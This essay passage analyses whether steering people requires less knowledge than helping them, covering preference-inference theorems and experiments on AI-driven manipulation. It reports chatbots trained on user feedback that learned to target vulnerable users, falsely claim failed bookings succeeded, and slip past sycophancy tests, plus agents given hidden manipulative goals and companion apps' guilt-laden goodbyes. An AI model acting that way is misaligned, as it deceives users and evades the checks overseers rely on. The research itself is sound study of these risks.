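Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. For example, penalising slow programs barely affects the indifferent pair, because that pair runs about as fast as the policy.

### What steering requires and what helping requires

Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still lead an AI to act differently. In physics, choosing between theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference. Armstrong's follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where general relativity predicts, and an engineer could use either. For preferences, a comment on the post gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee and has never tried heroin. One AI might conclude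 that the coffee is a mistake and help them drink less, while another might conclude that the mistake is avoiding heroin.

The theorem suggests that steering someone takes less knowledge than helping them, though Armstrong and Mindermann do not draw this inference. To steer Ana, a betting company needs only her policy. It searches the situations it can create for one in which she bets, and finds the free bet at half past eleven on a lonely night. All four readings predict that she will accept, so the company doesn't need to choose among them. To help Ana, an assistant needs her policy and must also judge which reading is right. It should discourage the bet if the saver reading is right, but leave her alone if the mood reading is.

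The inference holds most clearly when the company knows Ana's whole policy. A real company has a limited record and must guess how she would react to offers she has never seen. An estimate of her values could improve its guesses, since, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy. Malice is also an exception, because someone who wants to hurt Ana, and not just sell her bets, has to know what would count as hurting her. The man who threatens to burn Carla's letters doesn't need that kind of knowledge, because he is after her money and only has to predict that she will pay.

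An AI can learn to predict what people will do by watching them, and those predictions are enough to steer them. But watching people doesn't give an assistant the judgement it needs to help them. This asymmetry is awkward for the proposal to limit an AI's knowledge.

### Overriding a person's values

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to define a form of manipulation they call *overriding* a person's reward function. Their example is a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and naively infers from their purchases that they really like the products. They intend the definition to distinguish such advertisements from informative ones.

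In this model, every situation contains a switch that the AI can set at the start. The person follows their usual policy unless the switch is on, in which case they follow a policy that perfectly serves another reward function chosen by the AI. The person's full policy covers both settings, since it includes what they do when someone manipulates or coerces them. On one account compatible with this policy, the person is always rational but has different values when the switch is on. On another, their values stay the same, but their behaviour no longer serves those values when the switch is on. Regret is high only on the second account.

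The paper therefore defines overriding relative to a compatible planner and reward function. An AI overrides the reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their policy leads to high regret. The free bet overrides Ana's values on the saver reading but not on the mood reading, so we can use the definition to classify an action only after choosing a reading.

The measure also has a defect that remains even when everyone agrees on the reading. Regret compares what the AI does with the best thing it could have done, rather than with doing nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that an AI which fails to make a person perfectly rational therefore also counts as overriding their values. Suppose that the saver reading is right, that Ana is lonely on six nights out of 30, and that a month is worth the number of nights on which she saves. If the assistant does nothing, the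 month is worth 24. If it suggests a site blocker that works half the time, the month is worth 27, and if it takes complete control of her decisions, 30. The regrets are 6, 3 and 0. By this measure, the suggestion overrides Ana's values more than the takeover, which doesn't override them at all.

Scoring each action against what would happen if the AI did nothing would fix part of this. The suggestion would then score +3, and a bookmaker's free bet on a calm night would score −1 if she took it, which seems right. But the takeover would still score highest, at +6. Armstrong and Mindermann say their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", and no choice of baseline would change that.

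The appendix also shows why an AI that tries to maximise a person's reward might override that person's values. Suppose the AI is 99% sure of someone's real values, which can yield a reward of at most 10. It assigns a 1% probability to the possibility that, once it has changed their behaviour, they will have new values that are very easy to satisfy and yield 100. If the change reduces the reward under their real values by only 0.5, to 9.5, its expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is more than the original maximum of 10. If the person is not fully rational, the AI can gain even without the 1% possibility, by turning them into a perfect pursuer of the values they already have.

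### Normative assumptions

People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that nobody can deduce from behaviour alone. These *normative assumptions* concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare this limit with David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

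We arrive at the saver reading if we make the normative assumption that what Ana chooses when calm shows what she wants at all times, and at the mood reading if we instead assume that people want whatever they choose at the moment they choose it. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which an AI needs few such assumptions, and people can supply them by labelling a few examples.

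Looking inside a person's head might provide evidence that behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him and have worked out from his manner that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But they would first have to know which parts of the procedure referred to the cards, and working that out for a human brain is itself hard.

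### Inferring biases and values together

Once researchers have made some normative assumptions, a program can estimate biases and values at the same time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for temptation using *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the appeal of a reward falls steeply over the first days of delay and slowly after that. If a reward *d* days away keeps 1/(1 + *d*) of its value, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because those feel like $3.44 and $3.23. They therefore plan to wait for the larger sum and change their mind when the day comes.

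The program by Evans and colleagues allowed for *naive* people, who do not foresee that they will give in to temptation, and *sophisticated* people, who foresee this and avoid the temptation. In one test, a simulated diner ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts. The program gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the cafe, because the diner took a detour on the way there that avoided a doughnut shop.

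When Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges, 27 of 50 people also chose the cafe, a result that could easily arise by chance. A larger experiment gives better support. In it, 120 people who had seen the diner visit the cafe before rated explanations involving temptation above the alternatives. Other groups, of 31 and 40 people, without this background more often explained the same routes by false beliefs or plain preference. People's conclusions about the diner depended heavily on what they already knew.

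If Ana installs a site blocker in the afternoon, a program of this kind would count that as evidence that she regards betting as a temptation. Theorem 1 still holds, because installing the blocker is another action, and some planner could account for it even if she did not regard betting that way. The program can reach a conclusion only because its designers restricted it to a small family of planners.

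Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated 12 kinds of decision-maker, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, on 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network served as the planner, and each method had 8,000 demonstrations. They scored each method by how much of the available reward someone would collect by pursuing the reward function it had inferred. They also tested how well it predicted the decision-maker's moves on new grids.

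| Method | Reward collected, average of all 12 | Moves predicted, fully rational decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume rationality with random noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near rationality | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

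The last row shows the theorem in practice. The method that learned everything from scratch predicted behaviour best but recovered almost nothing about what the decision-maker valued. Evans and colleagues had warned of this with the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model could accurately predict when the person will smoke and still get their values wrong. Both successful learning methods in the table depend on an extra assumption. One uses 7,000 demonstrations for which the researchers already know the rewards, and the other starts from the assumption that people are roughly rational.

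Learning the planner also reduced the reward collected, because the neural network planned imprecisely. For a fully rational decision-maker, an exact planner collected 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards collected 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases, at least with the networks of 2019.

### When a weakness reveals a value

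Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biases can make it easier to infer what people want. They simulated people with various biases and let an observer infer their rewards using a correct model of the bias. In small random environments, every kind of bias except one revealed more about the rewards, at some strength, than perfect rationality did.

Their driving simulation shows why. A driver merging into a lane had one of four possible reward functions, so an observer needed two bits of information to identify the right one. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about one bit, those who planned five steps ahead revealed about 0.8, and those who planned seven steps ahead revealed less than a hundredth of a bit. The far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, whereas the short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they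 cared enough about speed.

Something similar could be true of Ana. If she were perfectly rational and wanted to save, she would save every night, whether she cared about it a little or a lot. If loneliness tempts her to spend, she will presumably resist more often the more she cares about saving, so how often she gives in is evidence of how much it matters to her. But an observer can infer this only if it understands how loneliness affects her. When Chan and colleagues had an observer treat a biased person as rational apart from random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better.

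This is direct evidence against a clean separation of the two kinds of knowledge. A model of Ana's lonely nights is exploitation-relevant, but removing it would make the assistant worse at working out what she values. The evidence comes entirely from simulations, though, because checking an inference about a real person would require knowing that person's true reward function. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers would have to infer that function using assumptions about the biases they wanted to study.

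The same difficulty limits any attempt to perfect the model of bias. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think a completely accurate model of how people act on their preferences will never be realistic. They therefore derive exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models lead to false conclusions about the person's rewards.

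### How much each assumption reveals

Research from 2025 and 2026 does not overturn Theorem 1, but it clarifies what observers can learn by making assumptions about the planner. If they assume that a person is rational apart from a standard kind of noise, the remaining ambiguity is mild. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour then determines the reward function up to a *potential*, an amount attached to each situation that shifts the rewards without changing the person's policy. Economists often remove this ambiguity by fixing the value of one option. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction in which the researchers set the value of giving up on the story to 0 and measured all other values relative to it.

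*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that the person is still learning and their regret becomes negligible over time. In general, an observer can then find out only which action the person prefers in each situation. That would reveal whether Ana prefers saving to betting, but not by how much. The assumption also begs the question in her case, since the dispute is about whether her regret is negligible.

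Other researchers assume specific flaws. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats people as rational except that paying attention takes effort. It finds that more than one combination of values and effort fits the behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates values and flaws together for AI systems that play repeated games, allowing for short-sightedness, a tendency to repeat moves, and occasional lapses.

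*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) comes closest to Ana's problem. It assumes that two cognitive systems influence every choice, one of which ranks the options deliberately. An observer who sees only choices between pairs of options can't separate the two systems' influence. But an observer who also sees how the odds between each pair of three options change when the third becomes available can work out the deliberate ranking. An assistant might compare how often Ana bets rather than saves with how often she does so when she could also ring her sister, and do the same for the other two pairs. If the model fits her, the assistant would learn how she ranks these options on deliberation. It would still need a normative assumption to treat that ranking as her values, because her choices don't establish that the deliberate system is the one that reflects what she values.

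*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* notes that reliable statements of preference or interventions can distinguish worlds that a passive record cannot tell apart. The assistant could ask Ana on a calm afternoon what she prefers, or offer her a site blocker and see whether she keeps it. Interventions help here because the record is incomplete, but they would add nothing in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where the AI already knows how Ana would respond to every offer and question. It still has to decide which of her responses to believe.

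## Experiments in which one model of people both helped and harmed

The argument that a bookmaker can steer Ana without knowing what she values rests on a theorem about idealised people. Researchers have tested this kind of steering in practice on several thousand real people. They fitted a model to people's choices, used it to search for ways of changing those choices, and tried the results on new participants. In two of these projects, they used the same model for a harmful goal and then for a helpful one, and it worked for both.

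### From a record of choices to an opponent

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (PNAS, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a small neural network, the *learner model*, to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then froze this network and used it as a simulated person to train a second program, the *adversary*, because the training needed far more attempts than human volunteers could provide. The adversary controlled what the simulated person experienced and learned by trial and error which experiences produced a target behaviour. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

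In the simplest task, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and won a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side, so neither side was better, but its goal was to get people to choose a target side. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to the choices of 484 people. When 157 new participants faced the adversary, they chose the target side 70% of the time.

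The adversary did this mainly through timing. It put rewards on the target side when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other side's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. For instance, when some simulated people tried the other side, won nothing and went straight back to the target, the adversary then put a reward on the side they had just left.

These tactics depended on the details of how people learn. In simulation, the adversary got the human learner model to choose the target 76.4% of the time. An adversary trained on Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards, got the same model to do so 58.1% of the time. Training on the wrong account of human learning reduced the adversary's advantage over chance by more than two thirds.

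The task is better evidence of steering than of harm, since neither square was worse and at most 50 cents was at stake. Another task in the same paper comes closer to harm. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared to cause as many mistakes as possible, without any information about the particular person. People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. They were trying to avoid errors, so the adversary made them do worse at their own goal, though only slightly.

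Dan and Loewenstein introduced the two-square task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), where they launched a competition to find out whether mathematical models influence people better than general psychological principles do. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one entry, which paid out on the target side in a regular pattern with growing gaps and suspended the pattern when someone chose the other side. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein concluded that the mathematical models had worked best.

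### Changing the goal and keeping the model

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained two opponents with different goals on one learner model, using a ten-round trust game. In each round, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much of the tripled sum to return.

The learner model was built from data on 232 people whose partner returned random amounts. They generally invested more after getting a larger share back. A selfish opponent was trained against the model to maximise its own earnings, and a fair opponent was trained to make both players' total earnings as equal as possible. The selfish opponent earned significantly more against 209 new participants than the fair one or a random one. In games with another 155 participants, the fair opponent left a significantly smaller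 gap between the players' earnings than either of the others.

Both opponents used early generosity to build trust. The selfish one returned up to 75% of the money in early rounds if the participant was investing very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair one also made large early repayments, but later returned money in proportion to what the participant invested. A participant could easily have failed to tell them apart after the first two rounds.

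Fairness in this game differs slightly from the participant's own good. Someone who invests *x* units leaves the two players with 20 + 2*x* between them, so an equal split gives each of them 10 + *x*. A participant who invests 10 therefore ends the round with 20, the same as if they had invested nothing. They gain only if the opponent persuades them to invest more than 10, and the most they can end a round with is 30. The fair opponent did try to raise investments, but the goal Dezfouli and colleagues had chosen for it was equality.

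Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, ran a similar test on people who make decisions with an AI's advice. Participants saw a case, the AI's recommendation and an explanation made up of scores for how much each detail of the case had contributed to the recommendation. For each of four tasks, Li and Yin used data from between 42 and 80 people to train a behaviour model that predicted what a person would decide after seeing a particular explanation.

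Li and Yin then started with random scores and adjusted them until the model predicted the decision they wanted. The only constraint was that the scores still had to favour the AI's recommendation overall. For the harmful goal, they wanted decisions that discriminated between two groups. For the helpful goal, they wanted people to accept the AI's advice when it was probably right and reject it when it was probably wrong. New participants made 15 decisions each, and Li and Yin compared them with people who saw explanations from two standard methods.

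| Task | Accuracy of behaviour model | Harmful goal | Effect on fairness | Effect of helpful goal on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether someone earns over $50,000 | 74% | Yes for men, no for women | Less fair | More accurate |
| Judge whether a defendant will reoffend | 79% | Yes for Black defendants, no for white ones | Less fair | More accurate |
| Judge whether a text is biased | 65% | Yes for Democratic-leaning texts, no for Republican-leaning ones | Less fair | More accurate |
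| Judge whether a text is toxic | 76% | Yes if the victim is white, no if the victim is Black | Marginally less fair (*p* < 0.1) | No significant difference |

The helpful version may have failed in the toxicity task because people were already right more than 80% of the time. The fairness results are slightly less consistent than they appear in the table. Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing how often people wrongly said yes about each group and how often they wrongly said no. They report an effect on wrong yeses for income, reoffending and (marginally) toxicity, and on wrong noes for bias. Still, a model that was right only 65% of the time was enough to shift people's decisions in both directions.

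Participants rated the altered and ordinary explanations similarly for transparency, usefulness, trust and several other qualities, with no significant differences whether the goal was harmful or helpful. This suggests that most people noticed nothing odd, although asking them directly whether someone had tampered with the explanations would have been a stricter test.

The helpful explanations were invented, just like the harmful ones, because Li and Yin produced them without access to the AI whose reasoning the explanations supposedly described. People made better decisions, but for reasons that were not the AI's real reasons. If manipulation means influencing people other than through their own assessment of reasons, the helpful explanations were arguably manipulative too, and the experiment compares harmful manipulation with benevolent manipulation.

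A later paper, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025) by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, applied the same method to groups. It studied a game in which four players shared a pool of money. In each round, a planner handed out money from the pool, the players decided how much to give back, and whatever they returned grew by 40%. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained an AI planner on these imitations to maximise the total that players kept.

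With 40 groups of real people, the AI planner produced a surplus about 150% above that of the best of three hand-designed rules and divided the money more equally. Under the AI planner, 65% of games lasted to the final round, and all four players were still active in 55% of those. Under the best rule, 60% of games lasted that long, but never with all four players. The planner often cut players off, but only for short periods, which gave those who had contributed little a chance to return. Koster and colleagues gave their planner only a benevolent goal, but their imitation players would presumably have been just as useful for training one to keep the money for itself.

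### What the helpful uses needed as well

Li and Yin's experiments fit the earlier suggestion that steering people takes less knowledge than helping them. To discriminate against women in the income task, they needed only the sex recorded in each case and a model of how people respond to explanations. To help people decide accurately, they also needed a good estimate of the correct answer, which they got by combining people's unaided judgements with the AI's recommendation.

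In each of these experiments, the researchers decided what would count as a good outcome and gave it to the program as a goal. The model of people predicted what they would do but did not represent what they wanted. The experiments therefore show that knowledge well suited to exploitation can also do good, but they do not test whether knowledge of a person's values can do harm. The stolen letters and Schelling's hostages remain better evidence on that question.

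Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, came closer to personal knowledge by measuring *need for cognition*, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys thinking. Participants chose exercise programmes for fictional people, with a simulated AI adviser that was wrong in more than a quarter of cases. On each question, the system could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or advice only on request. The researchers used data from 142 people to work out which kind of help to give to whom and when, then tested the results in experiments with 316 and 964 people.

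People who used the version of the system designed for accurate decisions decided more accurately than those who always received a recommendation and an explanation. This held in both experiments, for people who scored high on need for cognition and for people who scored low. In the larger experiment, low scorers were right 77% of the time with this version, while the AI alone was right 73%. The version designed to help people learn about exercise had weak benefits. Low scorers learned more from it than from the accuracy version in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second.

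Personal knowledge probably contributed less to the improvement in accuracy than it seems to have. Much of the improvement came from withholding advice when the AI was wrong, which the system could do because Buçinca and colleagues had labeled those cases for it. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Need for cognition made no significant difference to which kinds of help the system chose for accuracy (*p* = 0.10), but it clearly affected the choices for learning (*p* = 0.002), where the benefits were hard to find.

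One result shows how a fact about personality can be used to help or harm people. Low scorers opened optional advice 21% of the time and high scorers 52%. A helpful system can therefore protect low scorers from doubtful advice by making them click to see it. A company could use the same fact to work out who is unlikely to open the page that lists its fees. If Ana rarely opens optional information, her assistant should put the month's losses at the top of the screen, while a bookmaker who knew this would put them behind a link. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such variables "may be used for nefarious purposes", including discrimination at work, and argue that users should decide what a system may track. They did not train a harmful version to test how well it would work.

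### Personal facts and safer answers

A system that lacks personal knowledge can also do harm. Reassurance that comforts one user may be dangerous for someone who is thinking about suicide, and a chatbot with no information about either will answer both the same way. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing the user helps. They assembled 14,000 scenarios on topics such as health, money and relationships, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Six language models answered each question with and without a profile of the user, which could include age, job, health, emotional state and any history of self-harm.

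The average safety score rose from 2.79 to 4.00 out of 5 when the models had the profile. Wu and colleagues also tried giving the models one fact at a time. Some facts did little, while the user's emotional state and mental health improved the answers most. A manipulator would want those same kinds of facts about Carla. An AI that could not represent grief would be less able to exploit her, but it would probably also give her worse answers.

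The size of the improvement is uncertain because of how Wu and colleagues measured safety. The score is an average of three ratings: sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the answer fits the user's circumstances. A model that has not seen the profile can hardly do well on the third, so part of the improvement comes from the scoring method. GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, gave the ratings and always saw the full profile. Its ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 350 cases, which makes them more credible, but the score still favors models that have seen the profile. The study also rated only the answers and did not follow real users to find out whether they were safer.

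A system may not need the whole profile. Wu and colleagues built one that asks the user questions until it estimates that it has enough information. It asked 2.7 on average and raised the score from 2.86 to 3.77 in a separate test. But the most useful facts varied by scenario. In a test on 50 scenarios, always supplying the same three facts (emotion, mental health and history of self-harm) did less well than supplying the best three for each. A designer who wanted to allow only the necessary personal facts would have trouble listing them in advance.

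Other tests found that personal information can fail to help or can make things worse. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested language models assumed to know the user's profile and found that they still failed to judge what was safe for that user. Asking them to reason step by step helped, but most models remained too unsafe for real use. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that when assistants remember earlier conversations, the stored context can make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, a question about poisons might seem innocent after months of talk about garden pests.

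These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, who mostly tested whether a model takes care of a troubled user. A profile can help with that and still make the model too trusting of a user who wants to do harm. The danger then comes from information about the user, but nobody is exploiting the user's weaknesses, so a line between value-relevant and exploitation-relevant knowledge would not address it.

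### Emotional skill in people

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in humans. In *The Jekyll and Hyde of emotional intelligence* (2011), Côté and colleagues studied *emotion-regulation knowledge*, or knowledge of how to manage feelings. In one study, players in a game could act for themselves or for the group. Those who cared more about being moral tended to act more generously, and this link was stronger among people with more emotion-regulation knowledge. In the other study, people higher in Machiavellianism, a tendency to use others for one's own ends, treated colleagues worse, and this link was also stronger among people with more of that knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* gives the humiliation of coworkers as an example of what such skill makes possible.

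The natural interpretation is that emotional knowledge helps people do what they already want to do. Someone who understands how Ben takes criticism can use that knowledge to teach him better or to bully him into giving up. But the results are correlational, so something else about emotionally skilled people might explain them. Côté and colleagues also studied kindness and cruelty in separate studies, using different measures for each.

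If this interpretation is right, emotional skill should be a poor predictor of whether someone manipulates others, because its effect depends on the person's aims. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Manipulation*, which covers 5,687 participants, found that people who rated their emotional abilities highly were slightly more likely to manipulate others for selfish ends (an effect size of 0.10). With a broader measure of emotional intelligence as a personality trait, the relationship was slightly negative (−0.16). Weak average relationships would appear if skill served kind and selfish aims alike, but they would also appear if skill hardly mattered.

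### Whether a model could support only the helpful use

None of these researchers tried to build a model of people that would work for the helpful goal and fail for the harmful one. Dezfouli and colleagues and Li and Yin wanted to find out what an accurate model made possible, so they had no reason to remove anything from it. Their results show that an ordinary predictive model can serve both goals, but not whether a more selective model could serve only the helpful one.

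Li and Yin's income task would be a good place to test this separation. Researchers could train one complete model of how people respond to explanations and another that lacked some chosen kind of knowledge. They would then use each model to try to help people decide accurately and, separately, to try to make them less fair to women. The separation would succeed if the reduced model still improved accuracy but no longer reduced fairness. If both effects shrank, the two uses would depend on the same knowledge, at least in that task.

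There are reasons to expect the second result. When a person can only say yes or no, a model that predicts which explanations lead to yes also predicts which ones lead to no. Whether a yes is helpful or harmful depends on the case, and the model may contain no information about that. Both opponents in the trust game also relied on the fact that people invest more after a generous repayment, so removing this knowledge would have hampered the fair opponent as well as the selfish one.

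On the other hand, the adversary that had practised on Q-learning performed poorly, which shows that exploitation can depend heavily on a detailed model. Some helpful uses may need much less detail. For example, a system that shows Ana her losses every evening does not need to predict her next click. But Dezfouli and colleagues did not test the fair opponent with a cruder model, so we cannot tell from their results which use a cruder model would impair more.

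A realistic test would also have to let the harmful side collect its own data. Li and Yin's income model came from 78 people who made 15 decisions each, and the researchers paid them less than $175 in total. Anyone who can observe about a thousand decisions could build a similar model. Removing the knowledge from an AI would therefore protect people from that AI's errors, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern, but would do much less to stop a company that can watch its customers.

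## How much personal knowledge manipulation requires

Withholding knowledge from an AI protects people only if the AI would have needed that knowledge to manipulate them. Facts about the individual are the easiest to withhold, since a developer can switch off a chatbot's memory or keep a user's records away from it without changing the model. Several studies from 2024 to 2026 help show whether this would give people much protection.

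Three kinds of knowledge could help a system manipulate Ana. *Personal facts* are about her in particular, for example that she bets when she is lonely at night. *General facts* are about people at large, for example that many hurry when an offer is about to end. *Trained skill* is what a system gains by trying things and keeping what works, as a betting app does when it tests 500 messages on its customers.

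### Finding the few who are vulnerable

The best evidence that manipulation can depend on personal facts comes from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to earn a thumbs up from users played by other language models. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In one setting, users told it about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing. Some users were "gameable", meaning that they rated encouragement highly, while the rest rated proper advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and still gave the others appropriate advice.

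The chatbot identified the gameable users without labels. It used the background that came with each conversation, which suggested that these users were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. In another version, the background did not mention gullibility, but the chatbot still learned to target those users.

A simplified calculation shows what the personal facts contributed. Suppose that encouragement pleases every gameable user and nobody else, and that good advice pleases everybody else. A chatbot that cannot tell users apart has to treat them all alike. If 2% are gameable, good advice pleases the other 98%, so training pushes the chatbot towards good advice for everyone. A chatbot that can tell users apart can please all of them by encouraging only the gameable 2%, which harms that group. Withholding personal facts would protect them. But if 60% of users were gameable, a chatbot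 without personal facts would learn to encourage everyone, including the 40% who would otherwise have received good advice.

Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the individual rater an AI developer pays to judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned such tricks and misled the raters about factual and programming questions.

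In another of their own settings, the chatbot also needed no personal facts to manipulate users. Users asked it to book a flight or something similar, and the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Because none of the users could see the failure, the chatbot had no reason to look for particular users to target.

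Targeting also makes manipulation harder to detect. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which often missed even the models that had learned to manipulate everyone. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's.

These results show that a fairly simple training method can produce targeting. Models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour from user feedback. The results don't show how often real people are gameable or how clearly their messages reveal it. The researchers divided the simulated users into two groups in advance, but real users would be much harder to sort.

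### Appeals that work without a profile

Experiments on real people mostly suggest that manipulators can succeed with little personal knowledge. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants discussed imaginary decisions with GPT-4o for at least ten turns. Some chose a product, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to respond to a problem, such as criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might be cheap to buy but require a subscription that eventually pushed the user over budget.

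A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A "strategy-enhanced" agent had the same objective and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which participants switched to a harmful option.

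| Type of decision | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the hidden objective.)

The list of strategies made almost no difference, though with about 39 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants' ratings of the options suggest the list helped the agent with purchases and hindered it with emotional problems. The hidden objective alone was enough to cause a great deal of harm. Most participants rated the manipulative agents as helpful.

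GPT-4o had presumably learned the common strategies from its training text, so the list added little to what it knew. All the agents, including the neutral one, also received the participant's personality traits, and the manipulative ones had instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with those traits. Sabour and colleagues therefore varied how explicitly the agent received general facts while giving every agent the same kind of personal facts, so their results don't show that the agents needed no psychology.

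*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but much larger comparison by Google DeepMind. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered public policies, investments or health supplements. Some participants talked to a model with a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. Others talked to a model that had the same goal but no instructions to use these tactics, and was told not to deceive them. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

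In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only the goal. Yet the two models had similar effects on most measures of what participants believed or did. The instructed model was more effective in a few cases, such as strengthening people's existing views about an investment. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, although the model may have used them more on people who were resisting. Akbulut and colleagues did not vary personal facts, and they leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work.

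Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, show how much a stock appeal can achieve. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none. Some manipulative replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that the chatbot would suffer without them.

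De Freitas and colleagues then tested fixed messages on 1,161 people who had talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. Those who received a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who received "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. They stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. A minute and a half is a small loss, and asking what the one more thing is seems reasonable, but among 250 participants who kept writing after one of the manipulative messages, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

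In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the same line worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. The longer conversation presumably revealed more about each person, but the chatbot didn't use that information in the line. This shows that a stock appeal works on near-strangers. Personal facts might still help, because a chatbot that had used the extra ten minutes to find a better line might have kept people longer.

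### What tailoring added to persuasion

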